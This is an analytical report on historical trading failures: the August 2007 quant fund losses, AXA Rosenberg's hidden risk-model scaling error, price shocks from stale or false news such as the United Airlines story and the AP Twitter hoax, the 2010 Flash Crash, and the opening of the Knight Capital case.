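### One large sale and many similar portfolios

Khandani and Lo propose that one or more large market-neutral portfolios were sold off quickly on 7 and 8 August, and that the sales caused every similar portfolio to lose money. They suspect the portfolios belonged to a fund or bank trading desk that ran many strategies and had lost money on American mortgages. Mortgage investments were hard to sell that summer, so a firm that needed cash or wanted to cut its risk would naturally have started with its shares, which were easy to sell.

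To close a market-neutral portfolio, a fund sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it has shorted. If this lowers the price of the shares it sells by 1% and raises the price of the shares it buys by 1%, another fund with the same positions at 8 to 1 leverage loses 4% of its capital on each side, or 8% in all. The market as a whole hardly moves, because one group's fall offsets the other's rise. If the second fund then cuts its positions to reduce its risk, its trades push both groups of shares further in the same directions and cause losses at a third fund.

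Two details fit this account. American and foreign share indexes rose on 7 and 8 August, so the selling probably did not come from ordinary funds that only own shares. The losses were also worst among medium-sized companies, where funds of this kind were likely to have invested. They mostly avoided the largest companies, where the strategy earned little, and the smallest, whose shares were hard to trade in quantity. Over the three bad days, the strategy lost around 9% without leverage in some of the middle size groups and 3.5% in the largest tenth of companies, but gained 2.5% in the smallest tenth.

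Friday's rebound is the best evidence that forced selling caused the losses. Prices that fall because somebody has to sell tend to recover once the selling stops, and most of these recovered within a day. If the strategies had stopped working because the companies had changed, prices should have stayed at their new levels.

The funds held similar shares because their researchers had searched the same price history and found the same patterns, such as the tendency of cheap shares to do well over time. Many managers also bought their risk models from the same few suppliers. A fund could own hundreds of different shares and still be poorly diversified if dozens of other funds had chosen them for the same reasons.

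In an example from Khandani and Lo, many funds buy every share with an odd identification number and short every share with an even one. The rule predicts nothing, but if one large fund closes its positions in a hurry, all the others lose money, as the funds did in August 2007. Funds sharing a strategy with excellent forecasts would lose money in the same way, so the losses alone are almost no evidence of whether the forecasts were any good.

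LTCM's collapse in 1998 had little visible effect on the same simulated strategy. Khandani and Lo suggest that this was because, compared with 2007, there was less money in such strategies, funds used less leverage, and fewer firms held both bonds and market-neutral share portfolios, so a loss on one rarely forced a sale of the other.

### Evidence from individual trades

In a second paper also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) looked for traces of the selling in about 805 million trades between July and September 2007. They built five market-neutral portfolios from well-known signals. Three bought shares that were cheap relative to book value, earnings or cash flow, and two bought shares whose price or earnings had been rising.

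Trading was unusually heavy in the shares that the five signals ranked highest and lowest, as would be expected if funds were closing portfolios built on those signals. For each day, Khandani and Lo measured how much of the difference in trading activity between companies the signals could explain. The figure never passed 5% before July. It began to climb in late July, exceeded 10% in early August, and stayed above 5% for the last three months of their sample, which ended in November.

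Their first paper had put most of the selling between 7 and 9 August, but later evidence suggests that funds began closing positions in July and continued until the end of the year. The selling was worst in the second week of August.

A faster version of the test strategy, which trades every five minutes, gave more precise timing. It showed a burst of selling on Wednesday 1 August between about 10:45 and 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on Monday 6 August from the opening until about 1 p.m. The second burst affected financial companies most. The daily version of the strategy had shown a gain that Monday, so a manager who looked only at daily results would have missed the start of the trouble.

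On Wednesday 8 August, the five-minute strategy's losses became about fifteen times as large. Khandani and Lo conjecture that market makers had pulled back. By 2007, much of the buying from hurried sellers came from high-frequency hedge funds. Unlike the New York Stock Exchange's specialists, these funds had no duty to keep trading, so they could stop after losing money on Monday and Tuesday. Heavier selling does not easily account for the sudden change, because the five signals, with one exception (rising prices), explained trading activity about as well on Monday and Tuesday as on Wednesday and Thursday. The argument is reasonable but indirect, since the trade records do not identify the traders and so cannot show who left.

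Trading had also become more expensive before the worst days. By 26 July, a trade of a given size moved the share price 50% more than at the start of the month. Khandani and Lo calculate that a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved the price as much as a $353,000 trade had on 2 July. The gap between those amounts is so large mainly because their formula uses the logarithm of the trade's size, so the 50% rise is the safer figure to use.

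Traders who had money and could wait did very well. The daily strategy's positions from 8 August earned 8.2% without leverage when held for five days.

### What the simulation cannot prove

The simulated losses are similar in size to the reported ones. By about 9 August, a large fund run by Renaissance Technologies was down 8.7% for the month, and Highbridge Capital Management's Statistical Opportunities Fund was down 18%. This similarity does not show that the simulated strategy held the same shares as the funds or lost money for the same reason. Khandani and Lo's daily test uses only American shares and the previous day's returns, and it excludes trading costs. Real funds used many signals, and some also traded abroad.

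The simulation also cannot show who sold first, or why. Khandani and Lo describe another possibility that would have produced the same prices. Several managers, worried about the mortgage market, might each have decided at the beginning of August to reduce leverage, without knowing how many others held the same shares. Each decision would have been prudent by itself. In that case, no sales were forced at the start, though some probably were by Thursday.

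Records from *prime brokers*, the banks that lend to hedge funds and hold their positions, could settle what happened, but Khandani and Lo had no access to them. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. A year later they withdrew that claim and suggested that even the traders most directly involved may not have understood the events as a whole.

### Were the models miscalibrated?

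The forecasts of which shares would do well were probably not the main problem, because the simulated strategy went back to earning money at about its earlier pace after the second week of August. Its edge had shrunk over the years but had not suddenly disappeared.

The funds underestimated their risk because they assumed that future losses would resemble past ones, and left out the chance that many funds with similar positions would sell together. Rothman, an investment bank analyst whom Khandani and Lo quote, wrote that the risk models understated the danger because they "were not calibrated for quant managers/models becoming our own asset class". LTCM had made the same mistake about its own size. But in 2007, as with portfolio insurance in 1987, the danger came from the funds' combined size, so a fund could have measured its own effect on prices correctly and still misjudged the risk.

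More price history would not have fixed this, because there had been no earlier week like it. Goldman Sachs's fund management arm argued afterwards that nobody could have forecast the extent of the selling. That is fair about the date and size, but some warning signs were public. Returns had been falling for a decade while the amount invested in these strategies grew, and anyone could work out how much leverage funds needed to make up for the lower returns.

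Khandani and Lo suggest another sign. When a fund's holdings are hard to sell, its return each month tends to be similar to the previous month's, partly because prices adjust slowly. Across the equity funds in their database, this similarity had been increasing since 2000. It would have been a weak signal to act on, because a fund that cut its leverage in 2004 would have looked mistaken for three years. A manager could still have used it to consider how large a loss the fund could survive, without predicting when the loss would come.

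### AXA Rosenberg's scaling error

In 2007, the fund manager AXA Rosenberg put faulty code into live trading. The error was unrelated to crowding among funds, but the 2008 financial crisis made it much harder to find.

Barr Rosenberg, a former Berkeley professor and pioneer of quantitative investing, co-founded the firm and was its chairman. The firm's system had the usual three parts: a model for finding underpriced shares, a risk model and an optimizer. The risk model covered the risks of individual companies and *common factor risks*, such as an industry slump, which affect many shares at once.

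Pittman describes what happened next, based on orders from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2007, two programmers connected a new version of the risk model to the optimizer. One part of the system used percentages and the other used decimals, so the optimizer read some numbers as a hundredth of their proper size and gave almost no weight to some of the common factor risks. The firm's simulations before the launch did not reveal the error, and nobody independent checked the programmers' code.

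By 2008, clients were complaining about poor returns and portfolios too heavily invested in certain industries, and a team in London began looking for the cause. In June 2009, an employee of the firm's research group in California found the error while working on the next version of the model. He wanted to correct it immediately, but a senior official, whom the SEC later identified as Rosenberg, decided to wait for an update planned for later that year. He told the staff not to inform the London team, the chief investment officer or the clients.

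The firm corrected the model for some clients by September 2009 and for the rest by November. According to the SEC, the chief executive and the full board learned of the error only in November. The firm told SEC inspectors about the error in late March 2010, after the SEC gave notice of an inspection, and told its clients soon afterwards. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the error on 24 April, about ten months after the employee had found it.

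In February 2011 the firm settled with the SEC, without admitting or denying the findings. It repaid clients $217 million and paid a penalty of at least $25 million, which Pittman puts at about $27 million. Rosenberg settled in September, paid $2.5 million and accepted a permanent ban from the industry.

This was a deployment fault, as this report uses the term, because the firm had approved a sound risk model but traded on code that did not match it. The error was accidental, unlike the unapproved parameter changes at the fund manager Two Sigma a decade later.

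### How one misplaced factor of 100 changes a portfolio

The SEC did not publish the firm's code, so the following example uses invented numbers and a single factor. An optimizer has to decide how much extra money to put into bank shares, compared with their normal share of the market. Write *x* for that extra amount as a fraction of the portfolio, *m* for the extra return it expects from banks, *s* for the volatility of that extra return, and *k* for how much the client dislikes risk. The optimizer chooses *x* to make this as large as possible:

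*x* × *m* − ½ × *k* × *s*² × *x*²

The answer is *x* = *m* / (*k* × *s*²). If *m* is 1%, *s* is 20% and *k* is 5, then *x* is 0.01 / 0.2, or 5% of the portfolio.

If a scaling error shrinks the risk term to one hundredth of its correct value, the optimizer divides by 0.002 instead of 0.2. It then sets the bank holding at 500% of the portfolio, a hundred times the correct amount.

In practice, another rule usually stops it long before that. If the client's guidelines allow at most 10% extra in any industry, the optimizer puts an extra 10% into banks, twice the proper amount. If banks then do 30% worse than the market, the portfolio loses 3% instead of 1.5%. The limit reduces the loss, but it also makes the error much harder to notice, because a portfolio manager sees a fairly large but permitted holding in an industry that the model rates highly.

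Doubling the risk term would have been a quick way to reveal the fault in this example. A correct optimizer would halve its extra holding from 5% to 2.5%. The faulty one would reduce its calculated extra holding from 500% to 250%, so its actual holding would stay at the 10% limit. The test does not depend on whether the portfolio has been making money, which is useful in a period when almost every similar fund is losing money.

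### How the financial crisis hid the error

The faulty code ran from 2007 to 2009, almost exactly the years of the financial crisis. Clients who compared AXA Rosenberg with its rivals saw that most of the rivals were doing badly too. Pittman cites one study in which three-quarters of quantitative managers trailed their peers between mid-2007 and 2010. One large client said that the firm's results had followed a similar trend to other quantitative managers' results, which made it very hard to tell whether the error had affected them.

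The crisis also produced the same symptom, because models that favour cheap shares were buying banks and other financial companies anyway. When clients complained that their portfolios held too much of certain industries, the managers could give a good explanation that applied to the whole sector.

The SEC found that the firm had blamed market volatility for results that were partly due to the error. This explanation was probably true in part, which made it more misleading than a plainly false one. It may have been an honest mistake before June 2009, since nobody at the firm is known to have found the error by then. After that, the people who knew about the error kept it from those who were looking for the cause of the results.

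### What the error cost, and who should pay

Pittman argues that the SEC exaggerated the importance of the error. A consultant hired by the firm found that the error had harmed 608 of 1,421 client portfolios, so it made no difference or improved results in the other 57%. One article Pittman cites put the total loss at 0.22% of assets, which is small compared with investors' losses in the crisis.

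That figure spreads the loss over every client. It corresponds to assets of about $100 billion, the top of the reported range of $70 billion to $100 billion. If the harmed portfolios were of average size, they held about $43 billion of that and lost roughly 0.5%. With total assets of $70 billion, they would have lost about 0.7%. Both losses are modest, but they are two or three times the figure that Pittman quotes.

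The loss also does not measure how much extra risk the clients bore. An optimizer that ignores a risk takes positions that may turn out well or badly. Some clients were lucky, but they had still borne the extra risk.

Pittman's legal objection is stronger. The most serious charges concerned what the firm did after June 2009, but the repayment covered losses from the day the faulty code was put into use. Pittman regards this as strict liability, under which a firm must pay for harm even if it was not at fault. All large programs contain errors, and the SEC does not make a traditional manager repay clients whenever an analyst makes a spreadsheet mistake. Pittman considers a model a form of research and thinks the law should treat mistakes in models like mistakes in other research. Pittman also objects to the SEC's suggestion that compliance officers, most of whom are not programmers, should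 help prevent coding errors.

Pittman is not neutral, because he and his former law firm, Dechert, had represented AXA Rosenberg, though not Rosenberg himself. He discloses this at the start of the article and writes that the firm did not review it.

The comparison with an analyst helps the firm for the two years in which nobody knew about the error, but much less after that. A traditional manager who found a serious mistake in an analyst's work, left it uncorrected for months and told the staff to hide it from clients would also be in trouble. Pittman replies that the orders contain no evidence that Rosenberg's decision to wait was unreasonable, or that telling others would have led to an earlier correction. But the SEC found that the research group had made only a rudimentary attempt to estimate the damage before Rosenberg decided to wait. Because both cases ended in settlements, no court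 decided whether a manager must repay clients for a coding error it had not found.

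## 2008 and 2013: trading on old and false news

On Monday, 8 September 2008, shares in the parent company of United Airlines lost three-quarters of their value within minutes because traders mistook a newspaper article from December 2002 for that morning's news.

The article had been accurate when it first appeared. United filed for bankruptcy protection in 2002 and left bankruptcy in 2006. On 23 April 2013, by contrast, hackers caused a brief fall in the whole market with a false report of explosions at the White House. Old and false news can do similar damage, but a trader needs different checks to catch each.

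### How a 2002 article became news again

The *Chicago Tribune* published the bankruptcy story on 10 December 2002, and a copy was still on the website of its sister paper, the *South Florida Sun-Sentinel*, in 2008. Early on Sunday, 7 September, one person opened that copy. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Single Web Hit Led to UAL Glitch, Tribune Says*, the site had so few readers at that hour that this visit alone put the story in its box of most-viewed business articles.

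Google's crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages for the search engine, soon found the new link. Cohen (2008), in *Update on United Airlines story*, reports from Google's records that the link was missing when the crawler copied the business page at 10:17 p.m. Pacific time on Saturday, and present when it returned 19 minutes later. The article had no date of its own, but the top of the web page displayed the current one, 7 September 2008, so Google News indexed the article as new.

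The old story then did no harm for about 33 hours, according to CJR's *UAL and Bloomberg, Revisited* (2008). According to The Register's *Google News farce triggers Wall Street sell-off* (2008), a reporter at Income Securities Advisors, a small Florida research firm, found it on Monday morning by searching Google News for "bankruptcy 2008". The firm then sent out a headline that United had filed for bankruptcy, which appeared on Bloomberg terminals, where much of Wall Street reads its news.

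*The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reconstructs what happened to the shares, which had closed at $12.30 on Friday.

| New York time, 8 September | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 a.m. | Research firm posts its summary | $11.85 |
| 10:57 a.m. | Steep fall begins | |
| 11:00 a.m. | Lowest price, 76% below Friday's close | $3.00 |
| 11:07 a.m. | Nasdaq halts trading | about $8 |
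| 12:30 p.m. | Trading resumes | about $11.25 |
| 4:00 p.m. | Close, 11.2% below Friday's | $10.92 |

United's shares had regained more than half of their loss before the halt. Accounts differ on whether Bloomberg carried United's denial at 11:06 or 11:16. If the later time is right, buyers had decided before the denial that the story was wrong, or that $3 was too low a price even if it was true.

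The article gave United's share price as 97 cents when the shares were trading at about $12, so anyone who read it could have found a reason to doubt it. A spokesman for the Tribune Company, which owned both newspapers, told Harvey (2008, *Probe into how Google mix-up caused $1 billion run on United*) that apparently nobody who passed the story on had read it.

### A week to recover

By Monday afternoon the mistake was public, yet the shares stayed down. To judge how much of this was due to the false alarm, Carvalho and colleagues estimated what the shares would have done without it. Their model is

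United's return = constant + *a* × market + *b* × airlines + *c* × oil + error

where each return is in excess of the interest rate, the market is the S&P 500, and "airlines" is a worldwide index of airline shares. They fitted it to 15-minute returns from March 2008 to the Friday before the event. The value of *a* was about 1.9, so a 1% rise in the market went with a 1.9% rise in United if the other two factors did not change. The three factors together explained about 40% of the variation in United's returns.

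The model's typical error over 15 minutes was 1.3%. A trading day has 26 such periods, so by the square-root rule for old prices, the typical error after three days is 1.3% × √78, or about 11%. At the end of Wednesday, United's shares were below the model's prediction by more than twice that amount. They returned to within one typical error only on the following Monday, and reached the predicted price on Tuesday, 16 September. The gap averaged 19% for the rest of the first week.

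Carvalho and colleagues looked for an explanation but did not find one. The shares had not become unusually expensive to trade, since the closing spread never exceeded three cents after the first day. A loss of trust in news about United might have made the shares unusually volatile, but they were not. United also had a large financing deal with the bank JPMorgan Chase, which was demanding more collateral from Lehman Brothers that same week, but adding bank shares to the model hardly changed the result.

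The United evidence covers one company in the week before Lehman's bankruptcy, and the model leaves most of United's price changes unexplained, so some of the gap between its actual and predicted prices may reflect other news. But four other large American airlines also fell by 26% to 32% on the false report and took about a week to return to their predicted prices, which bad luck at United alone cannot explain. A trader with borrowed money could have faced margin calls all that week, even though everyone knew that a mistake had caused the fall.

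### Did programs do the selling?

A *New York Times* article reprinted in PeaceWorks' *Financial Trading by Machines that Capture "Emotional Context"* (2008) blamed most of the damage on programs that collect news from the web and programs that trade on it. The trading programs scored each word, with "bankrupt" counting for more than "anxiety", and traded when the total passed a threshold. Such a program would have sold on the United story without taking into account the 97-cent share price.

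However, the article relied on interviews and offered no trading records. Some of these interviews were with executives at Thomson Reuters and StreamBase, which sold news feeds and software to automated traders. The executives knew the business well, but they were describing how such a fall could happen. Two days after the event, Ovide and Vascellaro (2008) still called the circumstances "murky" in *UAL Story Blame Is Placed on Computer*.

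Emanuel Derman, a physicist who had built financial models at Goldman Sachs, doubts in *Artificial Intelligence/ Natural Stupidity* that many firms would let a machine trade on a news story without somebody glancing at it. He thinks hasty people probably sold first and programs that follow price trends joined in.

The timing supports him. The article had been on Google News since Sunday, and the stock market had been open for almost an hour and a half on Monday before United's shares reacted. Programs searching the web for bad news should have sold when the market opened. Even after the Bloomberg headline, about four minutes passed before the steep fall, while a program would have needed only a fraction of a second to react. The press gave slightly different times for the headline, but the differences don't affect the 33 hours that passed without a reaction.

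A fall of this size can happen without programs that read news. In August 2000, when traders made little use of such programs, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex cut its share price by more than 58% before trading stopped.

Simpler automation may still have made United's fall much worse. A *stop-loss order* is a standing instruction to sell if the price drops to a chosen level, and Marketplace (2008) suggested that these orders had triggered the sale of many people's shares during the fall. A study by Lei and Li, summarised by Carvalho and colleagues, found that traders made heavy use of orders that take the best offers on several exchanges at once. Trades became more frequent, though not larger. This pattern looks like automated trading, but a person who wants to sell quickly can use the same kind of order.

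### Who lost money on United

The commonly reported loss of more than $1 billion is the fall in the company's market value at the lowest share price. Most shareholders did not sell at that price, and their shares had regained most of the lost value by the afternoon.

Nasdaq let every trade between 10:55 and 11:08 stand and allowed no appeal, so the people who sold in those few minutes lost money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *United's shares plunge 76% on bogus bankruptcy report* (2008). Frank Ahrens, a *Washington Post* reporter, told PBS NewsHour that more than 15 million shares had changed hands within minutes. If all 15 million had sold at $3 and been worth $11.25 when trading resumed, the sellers would have lost about $124 million to the buyers. The real figure was probably far lower, since many of the trades were at higher prices.

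Neither the press nor Carvalho and colleagues identify the sellers. They could have been hedge funds with news-reading programs, private investors with stop-loss orders, or professionals who saw the headline and panicked. The case strongly suggests that old news can move a price, but it is weak evidence that any particular automated trader lost money because of it.

### The Associated Press hoax

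At 1:07:50 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the official Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) posted a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow fell about 1%, from 14,699 to 14,555, and the S&P 500 fell 0.93%. International Business Times, citing Reuters, put the S&P 500 loss at $136.5 billion. The fall lasted two minutes, according to the Press Herald. AP and the White House soon denied the report, and prices recovered almost as fast as they had fallen.

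Gambini (2015) recounts in *With One False Tweet, Computer-Based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic* that many people blamed computers because the fall was so quick. The best evidence on whether computers started it comes from Eric Hunsader, who ran the market data firm Nanex and spoke to Fortune (2013). He found that high-frequency firms first reacted 15 seconds after the tweet. That is a long time for a program built to respond in thousandths of a second, but about how long a person would take to read a short message and decide to sell. He concluded that people made the first trades and that programs then followed the falling price, perhaps faster than usual because some had already detected the bad news.

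Hunsader's explanation is close to Derman's account of United and rests on better data. It is still an inference from timing, because market data do not show whether a person or a program placed an order. Some programs could read tweets, an ability StreamBase had offered clients since 2009. But by one 2012 estimate, nearly a third of high-frequency firms were considering whether to use sources such as news articles, which suggests that many had not started.

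Nobody has a good count of the losses here either. Hunsader thought slow traders, such as mutual funds, had each lost a little to faster ones.

### The tariff headline of April 2025

On 7 April 2025, American shares had been falling for days because of President Trump's new tariffs. Then a headline spread that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. Roberts (2025) reports in *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause* that the S&P 500 rose by more than 7% and then lost nearly all of that gain.

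Hassett had said nothing of the kind. Asked about a pause on Fox News at about 8:30 that morning, he replied only that the president would decide. Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*, traces the spread of the false version:

- 10:09 a.m.: share prices start to climb.
- 10:11 a.m.: an account on X (formerly Twitter) with about 700 followers posts the headline.
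- 10:13 a.m.: "Walter Bloomberg", an anonymous account with 850,000 followers and no connection to the news company, repeats it.
- Around 10:14 a.m.: presenters on the business channel CNBC, looking for a reason for the rally, repeat it on air. Reuters then publishes a story based on CNBC's.
- 10:33 a.m.: CNBC reports a White House denial.

The reports on X, CNBC and Reuters were not independent, because Reuters had relied on CNBC, and CNBC was repeating what was already circulating. The rally was not independent confirmation either, since traders were buying because of the headline. Yet the people behind the Walter Bloomberg account told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had judged the headline credible partly because the market was moving.

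Prices began to rise before the first post on X, so programs reading X probably did not start the rally. The first account to post the headline later said that trading desks had been passing it around since 10:09. Nobody has traced the headline further back, and Czopek's timeline does not show how much of the buying was automated.

Two days later, Trump announced a 90-day pause on some tariffs for every country except China. The 7 April headline was still false, because Hassett had not said it, but the White House's denial was a poor predictor of what happened next.

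A genuine account that hasn't been hacked can also post false news. On 10 March 2026, during the war with Iran, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright's account announced that the navy had escorted an oil tanker through the Strait of Hormuz. Bloomberg's *US Didn't Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026) reports that oil prices, already falling, fell further and then recovered part of the drop after the post disappeared about 15 minutes later. The White House confirmed that no escort had taken place.

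### Checking the date and checking the source

Checking when the text first appeared would have caught the United story. Google's software did look for a date, but it used the one that the newspaper's website printed above the old article. To find when a text first appeared, a trader needs to compare it with an archive of past news. A search for the same wording would have led to the *Chicago Tribune* of December 2002. Comparing the story's 97-cent share price with the current one would also have worked.

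None of these checks would have caught the AP hoax. The tweet was seconds old, its timestamp was correct, no archive contained an earlier copy, and it came from the real account of a trusted news agency. A trader could have exposed it only by asking someone who would know, such as the White House or an AP editor. The recording of Hassett's interview would have been enough to expose the tariff headline. A person, a program that counts words and a language model that reads the news all need an outside source to catch such errors.

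The archive check is also much cheaper, because the archive already exists and a program can search it almost at once. A second source may take minutes to appear, and waiting is expensive if the news is true. Suppose United's shares are worth $12 if the bankruptcy story is false and $1 if it is true, roughly their price in 2002. Selling at a price *P* makes sense only if the probability that the story is true is greater than

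(12 − *P*) / (12 − 1)

| Price the seller can get | Probability needed to justify selling |
|---|---|
| $11.50 | 5% |
| $9 | 27% |
| $6 | 55% |
| $3 | 82% |

The first person to see the headline could reasonably sell even if the story was probably false, but three minutes after the price began to fall, a seller needed to be almost sure it was true. A stop-loss order sells only after the price has dropped, when a seller needs more certainty, and it sells regardless of the cause.

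## 2010 to 2013: the Flash Crash, Knight Capital and HanMag Securities

Unlike a stop-loss order, which waits for the price to fall before it sells, a much larger selling program on 6 May 2010 ignored the price. That afternoon, in what traders called the Flash Crash, futures on the S&P 500 index fell by more than 5% in under five minutes, and the Dow was soon almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below its previous close. Prices recovered most of the sudden fall within about 20 minutes.

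That program ran as its users intended. Two brokers, Knight Capital in 2012 and HanMag Securities in 2013, lost money through simpler mistakes. Knight left old code on a server, and somebody at HanMag typed a zero into a settings box.

### A seller that followed the volume

The main official account of the Flash Crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the SEC, which regulate American futures and shares. At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, to protect shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The regulators did not name the company, but the press soon identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas.

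The timing was bad because investors were worried about European government debt that afternoon, and the waiting orders to buy E-minis had shrunk by more than half since the morning.

The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the E-mini trading volume over the previous minute, with no minimum price and no schedule. For a sale of the same size some months earlier, the company had combined manual trading with programs that adjusted for price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May, the program sold 75,000 in about 20 minutes.

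On an ordinary day, volume is a sensible guide to how much selling a market can absorb. If investors trade 20,000 contracts in a minute, some of them would probably buy another 1,800. But volume counts trades, and one contract can change hands many times. High-frequency traders buy from sellers in a hurry and try to sell again within seconds or minutes. If ten of them buy the same contract in turn, volume rises by ten contracts even though none of them wants to keep it.

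The program's own sales could therefore increase the volume it was measuring. Suppose that other investors trade *B* contracts a minute, that the program sells a share *p* of the previous minute's volume, and that each contract it sells changes hands *k* times in the next minute, counting the program's sale. Then

volume next minute = *B* + *k* × *p* × volume this minute

With *p* at 9%, volume settles about 10% above *B* if *k* is 1, and 82% above if *k* is 5. If *k* is 10, volume settles at ten times *B*, and the program sells ten times as fast as it would have if it had ignored the trades it caused. Once *k* passes 11, volume keeps growing until the program runs out of contracts to sell. Real traders do not pass contracts on at a constant rate, but the calculation shows why even 9% could become dangerous.

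In 14 seconds at about 2:45 p.m., high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 E-minis, about half of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The CFTC and SEC called this "hot potato" trading. Under the 9% rule, that volume allowed the sale of another 2,430 contracts, about twelve times as many as those traders had added.

The 9% setting suited a market in which volume reflected the number of willing buyers, but it was miscalibrated for 6 May. The program's inputs were current and its arithmetic was presumably right, so neither a newer price feed nor a code review would have helped. Either a minimum price or a cap on contracts per minute would have helped. A cap based on the pace of the earlier sale would have been about 250 contracts per minute.

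### A five-second pause

By 2:45:28 p.m., the waiting orders to buy E-minis had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The price had dropped 1.7% in 15 seconds.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds because it detected that the next trades would set off a chain of stop-loss orders and push the price outside a preset range. When trading resumed, there were fewer sellers and more buyers. The price steadied and soon began to rise, although the fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51.

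Five seconds is too short for most people to read the news and decide what to do, but it is long for a program. During the pause, the fast traders could not pass contracts to each other, and anyone who thought the price was too low had time to place an order. The quick recovery is good evidence that the problem was a temporary shortage of buyers. It is weaker evidence that the pause alone ended the fall, because nobody can know what would have happened without it.

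### Why cautious market makers made things worse

The worst minutes for individual shares came after the futures had begun to recover. Many market makers' programs had automatically stopped trading because prices were moving so fast, and their owners then had to decide whether to restart them.

They had good reasons to hesitate. Many firms received New York Stock Exchange prices both directly from the exchange and through a combined feed covering all American exchanges. On 6 May, the exchange's quotes reached the combined feed late. At the rate prices fell in the last 15 seconds before the futures pause, a price five seconds old would have been nearly 0.6% too high. Firms that compared the two feeds saw a disagreement, and firms that watched for implausible moves saw those too, but neither check could show whether the data or the market had failed.

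The market makers also worried that exchanges would cancel trades at extreme prices. If a firm bought a share for $10 and sold it minutes later for $30, and the exchange cancelled only the purchase, the firm would owe a share worth $30.

The CFTC and SEC concluded that delayed data did not cause the crash, but that doubts about data affected how firms behaved. It was prudent for any single firm to stop trading, because a market maker that doubts its price feed should not post binding offers. But when many firms stop at once, sellers have nobody to trade with. The funds of August 2007 had a similar problem when each cut its own risk by selling what the others held.

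Some orders traded against *stub quotes*, which market makers posted at extreme prices, such as one cent or $100,000, to meet a formal duty to quote. They never expected anyone to trade at those prices. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, worth about $40, briefly traded at a cent.

After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. Trades closer to the earlier prices stood, so someone who had sold at 55% below the 2:40 p.m. price took the loss.

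### Did the fund company cause it?

Regulators traced the start of the crash to the fund company's sale, but many people in the industry disagreed. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that not all traders were convinced, and its headline suggested that the hot-potato trading might be a red herring.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and that the company sold more than half of them while the market was rising. The exchange had an interest in defending its market, as it had in 1987, but its figures fit those of the regulators. They counted about 35,000 contracts sold by the program before the pause, which leaves about 40,000 sold afterwards.

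The program's 1.3% share of volume is not a very useful measure of its size, because the case against the program is that volume overstated the supply of buyers. A better comparison is with the investors who wanted to change their holdings. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the sellers among them sold about 80,000 contracts net, including 35,000 from the program, while the buyers took about 50,000. Without the program, the two sides would have been roughly balanced if everyone else had behaved the same way.

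Andrei Kirilenko, a former chief economist of the CFTC, and colleagues examined exchange records for 3 to 6 May 2010 that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. They found that high-frequency traders traded in much the same way on 6 May as on the previous three days. They argue that these traders did not start the crash but made it worse by trying to get rid of their positions at the same moment as everyone else. This supports the regulators' description of the hot-potato trading.

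Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen put more weight on the connection between markets. Investors can buy the S&P 500 through E-mini futures or through SPY, a fund whose shares trade on an exchange. Index arbitrage normally keeps the two prices together, so a large sale of futures also reaches buyers in the share market. Menkveld and Yueshen found that this arbitrage broke down shortly before the steepest fall. The fund company selling futures then had fewer buyers than usual, which would explain why its sale did much more damage than an earlier one of the same size.

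The program could have contributed to the crash under either explanation. The explanations differ more in the remedies they support. A slower program would help under both, but only the second gives a strong reason to protect the links between markets.

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, whom American prosecutors also blamed for the crash. He traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London and had used a program for *spoofing*, which means placing orders the trader plans to cancel, so that others see more selling than there really is. According to the authorities, his false sell orders on 6 May 2010 were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up at least a fifth of all visible sell orders for a time. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

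Sarao's plea does not establish that he caused the crash. According to the CFTC's timeline, he switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest fall, and he had done similar things on many other days without a crash. His false orders may have discouraged some buyers earlier in the afternoon. If so, he was at most a contributor, since the market already had a large seller and very few buyers.

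### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital was one of the largest American brokers and accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its systems spent about 45 minutes buying and selling shares that neither Knight nor its customers wanted. Knight lost more than $460 million.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the fault in unusual detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the agency's findings.

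The system was an order router called SMARS. It split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. Knight had stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers.

While Power Peg was in use, it counted the shares it bought or sold for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting code to an earlier step in SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still stopped when an order was complete. It no longer did, but this had no effect as long as nobody used Power Peg.

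In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The programmers reused a *flag*, an on/off setting attached to each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. They intended to delete the Power Peg code so that the flag would switch on the new code instead. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on its eight SMARS servers. A technician missed one server, and no second person checked the work.

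When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders for each parent order without stopping. Another part of Knight's software detected that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS.

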